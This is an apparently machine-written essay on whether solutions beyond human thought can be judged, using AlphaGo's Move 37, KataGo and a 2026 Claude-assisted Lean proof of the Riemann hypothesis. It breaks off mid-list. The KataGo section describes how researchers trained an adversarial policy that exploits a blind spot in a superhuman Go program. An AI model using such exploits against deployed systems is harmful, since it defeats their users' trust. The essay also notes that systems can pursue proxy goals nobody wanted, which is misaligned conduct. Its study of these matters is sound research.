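# Superintelligence and solutions no human has conceived: whether they can be judged better or worse

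## What a solution beyond human thought would be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good added that this would be the last invention people ever needed to make, because the machine could then do the inventing.

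People who write about superintelligence usually expect it to produce proofs, cures, machines and policies that no human has thought of. Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, that every invention, philosophical idea and scientific theory so far had come from the human intellect. A machine that invents things breaks that pattern. An unconceived solution is one that no human had thought of when the machine produced it. People may or may not be able to follow it once they see it, and it may or may not make them better off. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop all sorts of technologies quickly, but called it an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad.

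In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the bar for superintelligence at a system more capable than large human organisations, rather than a single clever person. They also warn that such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions of three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

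*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's illustration of a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day of just under nine hours. The results might astonish everybody, but a human mind would have reached them given a thousand years, so speed alone does not put them beyond human thought. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise distinguished an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence.

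Collective superintelligence does best on work that people can split into parts and do in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. If Weyl is right, collective superintelligence has long been producing things that no individual could design alone, such as airliners, yet nobody thinks of an airliner as beyond human thought.

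According to the reading guide's summary, a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things other animals cannot. A dog could not learn long division even with more time or the help of other dogs. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) similarly compares speed superintelligence to a faster human and collective superintelligence to a group of humans, and describes only the quality form as doing what humans can't. Quality superintelligence is therefore the only form that can clearly be expected to produce solutions of a new kind.

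Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it can do by building other systems. His three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) are good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. For example, a fast mind that does a thousand years of thinking in a day could use that time to design a better kind of mind.

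The other reason is an argument that quality of thought reduces to speed. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can carry out the steps of any computer program, so they could eventually compute whatever it computes. This seems right about outputs, but speed doesn't guarantee that the person understands the answer. Somebody would have to give them the program first, and they could follow every step with no idea what the whole was for, much as one can copy out a page in an unfamiliar language.

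### How anyone would recognise one

None of this helps an outsider who has to decide whether a particular machine has gone beyond human thought. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, a French book chapter by a philosopher and a cognitive scientist, propose a way of detecting such a system by its effects. It would supply, perhaps without anyone asking, information or solutions that meet three conditions:

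1. they turn out to be correct;
2. people could not have discovered them by their own means;
3. people cannot conceive how the system obtained them.

The condition of correctness implicitly requires that somebody can confirm the solution is correct, so a solution that nobody can confirm fails the condition, however good it may be.

The condition about human means is a claim about what people could have done, which is hard to prove. It also needs some limit, because ordinary computers do things every day that no person could. Andler and Khamassi give the example of putting a trillion words in alphabetical order, which a computer can do but a person, who lives for fewer than three billion seconds, cannot. They don't count this as superintelligence. They would set aside tasks that need only "purely quantitative" computing power, though they concede that this notion needs clarifying. The same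 intuition makes raw speed seem insufficient.

The last condition concerns where a solution came from, and a baffling origin can become less baffling once it is explained. Andler (2023), in *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, opens with a story, which he accepts for the sake of argument, about a pregnant dolphin that signals to a researcher that the researcher is pregnant too, which she had not known. The information is correct and its source is astonishing, but less so once biologists bring in echolocation, the dolphin's sense for the echoes of its own clicks. A pregnancy test would have given the same information, so the dolphin's message would fail the condition of being beyond human means anyway.

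Andler and Khamassi present this as a test for a system that goes clearly beyond present ones in some respect but neither equals nor exceeds human intelligence as a whole, not for superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense. Such a system could come from continuing the current path of AI development, and it would never pass through a human level. They call it a strange intelligence and suggest that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may already be one version of it. They think fears that machines of properly superhuman intelligence will subjugate or wipe out humanity are exaggerated.

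Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the same phrase and give a fuller argument for expecting no humanlike phase. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no way of weighting them is uniquely right, so there is no single scale on which a machine must match humans before surpassing them. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with blunders few humans would make, sometimes within the same domain.

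If that is right, unconceived solutions do not require superintelligence, and some already exist. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used a ChatGPT model to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a question about sets of numbers that had been open for about sixty years. The model supplied the main logical step, which leading mathematicians then verified. The solution therefore meets the condition of correctness, but it is much less clear that it meets the others. Sixty years without a solution does not show that nobody could have found one, and the mathematicians could follow the reasoning.

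### Four grades of "beyond"

"Beyond human thought" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to grade them.

1. Nobody has thought of the solution yet, though somebody might have in time. The Erdős proof belongs at least here.
2. Nobody could find the solution without help, but people can follow it once they see it.
3. People have the solution in front of them and do not understand it. They may still be able to see that it works. Surgeons used ether from the 1840s without knowing how it put their patients under.
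4. No human could understand the solution, even with help and as much time as they liked. This is a humanly inconceivable solution.

A solution passes Andler and Khamassi's test only if people could not reach it by human means alone. They might still understand it perfectly, even without knowing how the machine found it.

It is hard to tell a solution people do not yet understand from one they never could, because in both cases the only evidence is that they have failed so far. Andler's book distinguishes problems, which are within reach, from enigmas, which people find stunning but also take as a challenge, and mysteries, which are so remote that people cannot imagine solving them. An unexplained solution may be an enigma that people have mistaken for a mystery. Philosophers disagree about whether any solution is permanently beyond human understanding.

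### Five kinds of independence

Talk of a machine "emancipating" itself from human intelligence conflates at least five things the machine might do without: human examples, methods, concepts, checking and aims.

A toddler can learn by trial which block fits through which hole in a shape-sorting toy, without examples from anyone. Ants settle on a short path to food by laying scent, a method people don't use. An online shop's software may group customers by what they buy, and some of the groups will match no concept the staff have a word for. A spam filter deletes a message before anyone sees it, so nobody checks that decision. A cat that goes out at night has its own aims.

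Each kind of independence can occur without the others. The spam filter acts unchecked, but it probably learned from messages that people had labelled, and it serves a human purpose. AlphaGo, a Go program, surprised professionals with its moves but still played for the win that the rules of Go define. Independence from human examples, methods and concepts makes a machine more likely to come up with something new, while independence from human checking and aims affects who gets to judge the result.

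Philosophers contest the independence of aims most. Andler and Khamassi distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy. An "autonomous" submarine that recovers an object from a wreck plots its own course and picks its own movements, but its autonomy is derived because an operator chose the mission and an engineer wrote the instructions. They argue that fears about existential risk presuppose original autonomy, and they find it hard to say what that would mean for a machine. In an earlier book, Andler calls a machine with true autonomy an unintelligible concept.

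This may be less reassuring than it seems, because a system can pursue something nobody wanted without choosing its aims in any deep sense. Its makers only have to set it to increase a number that leaves out part of what they cared about. Still, the distinction is real. On Andler and Khamassi's view, a machine could be free of human examples, methods, concepts and checking and still work towards an end that people had given it.

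### Finding an answer and checking it

People can often judge solutions they could not have found, because checking an answer may be far easier than finding it. Suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633. A simple method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first twenty-three primes fail, and the twenty-fourth, 89, works. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

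There is also a cleverer way to find the factors. The square of 93 is 8,649, which is 16 more than 8,633, and 16 is the square of 4. So

$$8633 = 93^2 - 4^2 = (93 - 4)(93 + 4) = 89 \times 97.$$

A faster machine finishes the twenty-four divisions sooner, while a person who spots the two squares does not need them. This illustrates on a small scale the difference between speed and quality. The difference does not matter to someone checking the answer, because the factors multiply to the same number however they were found. People can therefore be sure that a solution is correct without knowing where it came from.

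But checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. Suppose the claim is that 8,647 has no factors except 1 and itself. The claim is true, but there are no factors to multiply together as a check. With school arithmetic, the checker has to try the same twenty-four primes as the finder. More broadly, Andler writes that programmers do not always have a way to make sure that a program's result meets their specification. A forecast that some policy will leave a country better off in fifty years is even harder to check, since the only direct check is to carry out the policy and wait, and even then nobody sees how the alternatives would have gone.

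### Correctness, worth and standards

Checking of this kind establishes correctness, meaning that a solution does what the stated problem requires. It doesn't establish the solution's worth, meaning whether it is, all things considered, good to have or carry out. Among recent achievements of AI, Genewein and colleagues mention a run that found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Flaws of this type let a user with limited rights gain control of a machine. A method for exploiting such a flaw is correct if it works, but its worth depends on who has it. The same code would be useful to a maintainer who wants to fix the flaw and disastrous in the hands of a thief.

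A solution's worth depends on a standard, meaning whatever determines what counts as better in a given comparison. Standards and solutions can change separately. A route planner that ranks journeys by minutes may find a shortcut that no driver has tried, which is a new solution under an old standard. If a driver then asks for the quietest roads instead, a slower but quieter route becomes the better one, even though the roads haven't changed.

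Even the definition of superintelligence involves standards. Bostrom's definition refers to "domains of interest", which depend on what someone is interested in. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), compared the machine with the best human brains in practically every field. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Superintelligence* (TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala) quotes the fields he singled out: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Including wisdom matters because a system that is by definition wiser than any human already sounds like a good judge of worth.

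In an interview with Nautilus, the computer scientist Hector Zenil describes a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. Some newer language models did worse on his team's test than their predecessors, which he takes as a sign that developers tune them to look intelligent on human-centred exams. Someone who judged the same models by those exams would rank them in the opposite order. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that for any formula that reduces intelligence to one number, another about as plausible gives a very different result.

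The claim that a superintelligence will find better solutions than any human has conceived is incomplete until someone specifies what standard "better" refers to and who sets it. In a game, the rules set the standard before play begins, so a move can be good whether or not any human had thought of it. A bridge design has to trade strength against cost, and a tax has to trade one person's income against another's, but these problems don't come with rules for making the trade. This raises the questions of whether people can judge an unconceived solution better or worse in such cases without first choosing what to value, and whether a superintelligence could make that choice for them.

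## Move 37 in Go, where the rules fix what is better

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture the other's stones by enclosing them. Whoever has more points at the end wins. Both players accept this rule before they start, so Go is about the easiest place to judge whether a move nobody had thought of was good.

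In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes the journalist Cade Metz's description of Move 37 in the second game, played on 10 March. AlphaGo turned away from a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone just beneath a single white one. The move might have made sense in another position, but nobody expected it there.

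The commentators did not know what to make of move 37. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was also confused at first. After about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the eighteen black stones already on the board. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo won the game and took a 2–0 lead. It went on to win the match 4–1. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a web page on the project, quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until this move convinced him that it was creative.

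After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That estimate doesn't support the stronger claim, from a Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, that the move contradicts all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would ever have played it. Google gave the same estimate for move 78 in game four, which Lee played and which helped him win the only game AlphaGo lost. A Go position also offers about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, people will play one of them about once every fifty turns. So Move 37 clearly belongs only to the lowest grade of "beyond human thought", because nobody seems to have thought of it, though somebody might have.

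### How AlphaGo came to play it

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Before the match in Seoul, DeepMind enlarged the program's neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers, called weights) and trained them for longer, but AlphaGo still worked in much the same way.

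The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the player's next move 57% of the time. They then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to make wins more likely. This copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

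The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, but this went badly because the network memorised how those games had ended. They therefore had the stronger policy network play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game.

AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which looks ahead by simulating many continuations from the current position. Each simulation has four steps.

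1. The program follows moves down the tree of continuations that it has explored so far. At each position $s$ it picks the move $a$ with the highest sum $Q(s,a) + u(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and $u$ is a bonus that favours moves the search has rarely tried.
2. At the edge of the tree it reaches a new position. The policy network gives each legal move from there a probability $P(s,a)$, which will affect the size of that move's bonus.
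3. The program evaluates the new position in two ways. The value network estimates the winner, and a much faster but weaker policy plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results.
4. It uses this average to update $Q$ for every move on the path.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations have gone through.

The bonus explains how such a search can settle on a move that the policy network rates as very unlikely. Its formula is

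$$u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, the sum counts all tries from that position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the search has run a million simulations. A favourite with a probability of 0.3 that it has tried 600,000 times has a bonus of about $0.0005c$. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that it has never tried has a bonus of $0.1c$, which is two hundred times as large. Unless the favourite's average result is much better, the search will at some point try the unlikely move. If the simulations through it go well, its $Q$ stays high and the search keeps coming back to it.

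The 1 in 10,000 figure for Move 37 was presumably the probability that the policy network assigned to it. If so, human games determined where AlphaGo looked first, but it chose its move using its estimates of who would win. For step 2, the researchers used the original network that imitated people because the search played better with it than with the stronger copy. They guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

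### Without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a successor to AlphaGo that had trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the details in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes a position and produces both a list of move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. It started with random weights and played against itself. Before each move it ran a tree search, which usually found stronger moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the weights $\theta$ to make this number as small as possible:

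$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the network's estimate $v$ is close to the actual result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The middle term is small when the network's move probabilities are close to the probabilities $\pi$ the search produced. The last term discourages very large weights. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from, and so on.

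After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, with the same time limits as in Seoul. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced a larger version, which beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, so the match between them is the nearest thing to a test of whether human examples had limited the programs. The test is imperfect because Master also had some hand-designed features.

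The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

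AlphaGo Zero therefore did without human examples and largely without human methods, though people still gave it the rules and the aim of winning.

### Winning chance and margin

Both programs learned from results of +1 and −1, so a win by half a point counted for as much as a win by fifty. This matches how tournaments work, but it is still a choice of standard, and another choice would have favoured other moves. Imagine a position with two candidates:

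- Move A wins 95% of the time, by half a point.
- Move B wins 85% of the time, by 20 points.

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, A averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and B averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so A is better. If the players instead bet a dollar on each point of the margin, and each move's losses are as large as its wins, A earns an average of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45 dollars and B earns 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 20 = 14 dollars, so B is better. B would remain better unless its losses averaged more than about 110 points.

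Someone who judged AlphaGo's moves by the margin of victory would therefore see some that look slack because they give up points. Whether they are bad moves depends on what the player wants. Some comparisons don't depend on this. For example, a third move that won 96% of the time by 25 points would beat both A and B by either standard.

Even with winning as the agreed standard, the percentages depend on who is playing, which the rules leave out. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues note that every position in a game like Go has a definite outcome if both sides play perfectly. Go tournaments usually give White extra points for moving second, including a half point that rules out ties, so with perfect play each position is either won or lost. If moves A and B both preserve a win, they are equally good for perfect players. A 95% chance of winning only makes sense for players who make mistakes.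 AlphaGo's value network estimated what would happen if AlphaGo's strong policy network played both sides.

Nobody can work out perfect play in Go. A game lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 possible moves at each, so there are roughly $250^{150}$ possible games, a number with 360 digits. There is presumably a fact about whether Move 37 preserved a winning position, but the evidence that it was a good move consists of the program's estimates, the opinions of strong players and the result. The result alone is weak evidence, since Lee might have lost to a more ordinary move too.

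### What players learned

It is hard to tell from professionals' results whether they have played better since AlphaGo, because every game between two professionals has one winner and one loser however well they play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) therefore used KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download, to judge individual moves. They studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated how often that move and the human's would win. If the estimates were 55% for KataGo's move and 52% for the human's, the human's decision scored 100 − 3 = 97.

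The scores barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their data. After 2016, professionals tended to play this novel move earlier in the game.

The link between novelty and quality is less simple than the paper's title suggests. Before the strong programs arrived, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves scored 0.60 points higher than they had before, and novel moves gained a further 0.52 points, which still left them about 0.09 points below other moves. Novel moves had nearly caught up, but this doesn't show that novelty itself made play better. Shin and colleagues leave it open whether the programs increased novelty and whether novelty then increased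 quality.

The researchers do have good evidence that players were not just memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, even though almost every game has reached a position no one has seen before by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. The researchers then added 600,000 computer moves to their data as if programs had played them before AlphaGo's victory. If players had only been copying, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

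Using KataGo as the judge is somewhat circular, because a professional who studied with such programs and learned to play like them would score higher even if their style of play were mistaken. KataGo is so much stronger than people that its evaluations are still good evidence about ordinary positions. But the study measures improvement by a program's estimates of winning chances, so a player who gave up a little safety for a bigger margin would score lower.

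There is also some evidence from chess that experts can learn ideas a program found for itself. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts that seemed to go beyond what people knew from the program. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving them. This suggests that the ideas were new to people but that people could learn them. Four players is a small group, though, and they were among the best in the world, so the result is weak evidence about what an average club player could learn.

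### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it and used it to analyse games. Apparently none of them had noticed a serious weakness in it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, which let the adversary anticipate its replies.

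Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It had left scattered stones inside KataGo's territory, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, these stopped that territory from counting. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. The method won 99.9% of games against KataGo without tree search, but it exploited the particular scoring rules more than any weakness at Go itself.

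The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the program is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

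Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned its trick by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

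KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08%, from positions with the trap already under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further. Using a slightly different version of the trap, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. The extra training took a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues thought much more defensive training might eventually make the attack too computationally demanding to be practical. Their tests end in mid-2023, so they don't show how well today's programs would resist such attacks.

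The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no ranking from best to worst fits all of these results. In head-to-head games, the adversary is better than KataGo. Judged by average results against the opponents a player normally meets, KataGo is better than any human. Judged by its worst matchup, KataGo looks no better than an amateur, because each has an opponent that beats it almost every time. The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but not how to combine many games into a verdict on a player.

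The weakness also limits how far KataGo can be used to judge human moves. Its estimates are probably reliable in the openings that Shin and colleagues studied, where large rings of stones rarely occur. In a position with such a ring, an amateur who knows the trick may judge correctly even when KataGo gives a wrong estimate with 99% confidence.

A perfect Go player would not have this problem, because no opponent could take a won position away from it. Idealised versions of learning by self-play provably find a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs have not achieved this. Even the ideal depends on Go being a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) discusses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. The total prize grows each time someone continues, but each player would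 rather stop than have the other stop on the next turn. The player with the last turn does best by stopping, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first turn. But in experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue for a while and earn more than they would by stopping at once. A machine that followed the textbook solution would do worse than an average human, even though the rules specify exactly what every outcome pays. Ismail leaves it to human experts to judge what counts as an above-average strategy in such games.

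## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, verified before it was understood

A player can win a game of Go after playing badly, so the result is weak evidence about any one move. But if every step of a mathematical proof follows from what came before, the conclusion is true, whoever wrote it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model. Within about a day other people had run the proof through several checking programs and declared it correct. Nobody fully understood it, including Alpöge, as he admitted.

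### What the hypothesis says

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only factors are 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 of the first hundred numbers but only 78,498 of the first million, or about one in thirteen. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates these counts. It gives about 78,627 for the first million, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

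The Riemann hypothesis limits how far such estimates can go wrong. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, in a paper about the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

The sum runs over all positive whole numbers $n$ and the product over all primes $p$, which is why the function carries information about primes. These formulas work only for some values of $s$, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has the form $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1 and $a$ is the real part.) The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

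Each of them adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If a zero has real part $\beta$, its wave grows roughly like $x^\beta$ as the count goes up to larger numbers $x$. The zeros also lie symmetrically around 1/2, so if one had a real part of 0.3, another would have 0.7, and that one's wave would grow faster. The errors are therefore smallest if every zero sits at 1/2. In that case, for every $x$ above 2,657,

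$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is Gauss's estimate. For a trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), out of some 37.6 billion primes. People have counted the primes that far anyway, but the hypothesis gives the same guarantee for numbers much too large for anyone to count up to.

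The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These describe how often primes appear in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33, ...

### Who found what

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. He attached the proof as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, instead of writing an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. Three days later Alpöge said this had been a joke (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

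His account of the work, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, starts from an older proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that in 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of some kind by building a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. For example, $(x-1)^3(x-2)^3$ is zero three times over at 1 and at 2. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero $m$ times over at each of $N$ points, then $N$ is at most $d/m$. A high $m$ therefore gives a tight limit.

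Mathematicians find the number $m$, called the multiplicity, by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem and found the right setting in which to try them on the real one. Claude then suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over primes up to $X$, or about a million lifts for a sum up to a trillion. He says Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end.

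Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its central ideas as a conflict between how divisible certain mathematical objects are and how large they can be. In the simplest case, a positive whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576, so if someone also shows that it is below a million, one of their assumptions was false.

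Alpöge's note is the only first-hand account of who contributed what. He admits in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which draws on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Crediting Claude is modest, but it also suits his employer, whose shares had started trading the day before. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

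In an earlier attempt in late July, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to settle the hypothesis. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the model tried more than 600 lines of attack and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. The later attempt may have succeeded because Alpöge directed it. But OpenAI announced an important partial result on 6 October, which is where the timeline in Alpöge's note begins, and he may also have used a better version of Claude, so we can't tell from this comparison how much he contributed.

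The proof depended on people in several ways. Language models learn from human writing, and the theory of theta lifts is human mathematics, so Claude relied on human examples and concepts, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. The method descends from Stepanov's. The aim was Alpöge's. After he graduated in 2014, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Claude may still have added new concepts. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports his first impression that the new one works very differently. The proof was most clearly independent of human checking, since no person had followed the steps when the mathematical community accepted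 them.

It's also unclear whether the theorem was beyond human means. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, called it credible and without major gaps. Masullo said it was not ready to submit, and it has no Lean version. If the draft is correct, a person could have proved the hypothesis by a different route, and Claude's proof would not meet Andler and Khamassi's condition that people could not have reached the solution by their own means.

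### What a Lean check establishes

The formal statement of the hypothesis existed before the proof did. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

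The statement includes the condition $s \neq 1$ because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one, and the condition excludes that point. Formalising a theorem involves many small decisions like this, and a wrong one can result in a different theorem.

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks the proof. It applies a few rules for building proofs out of other proofs. For example, it accepts a proof of A and a proof that A implies B as a proof of B, but rejects the same two proofs as a proof of C. This is why it doesn't matter that language models make mistakes. Claude could propose thousands of bad steps, and the kernel would reject them all.

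A proof can be valid step by step and still cheat, by assuming what it ought to prove. Lean can therefore list every axiom on which a theorem depends, including any placeholder that stands in for an unfinished step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of his own checks, which unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarises. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the kernel accepted them when he ran them through it again. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms:

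- two statements that imply each other count as equal;
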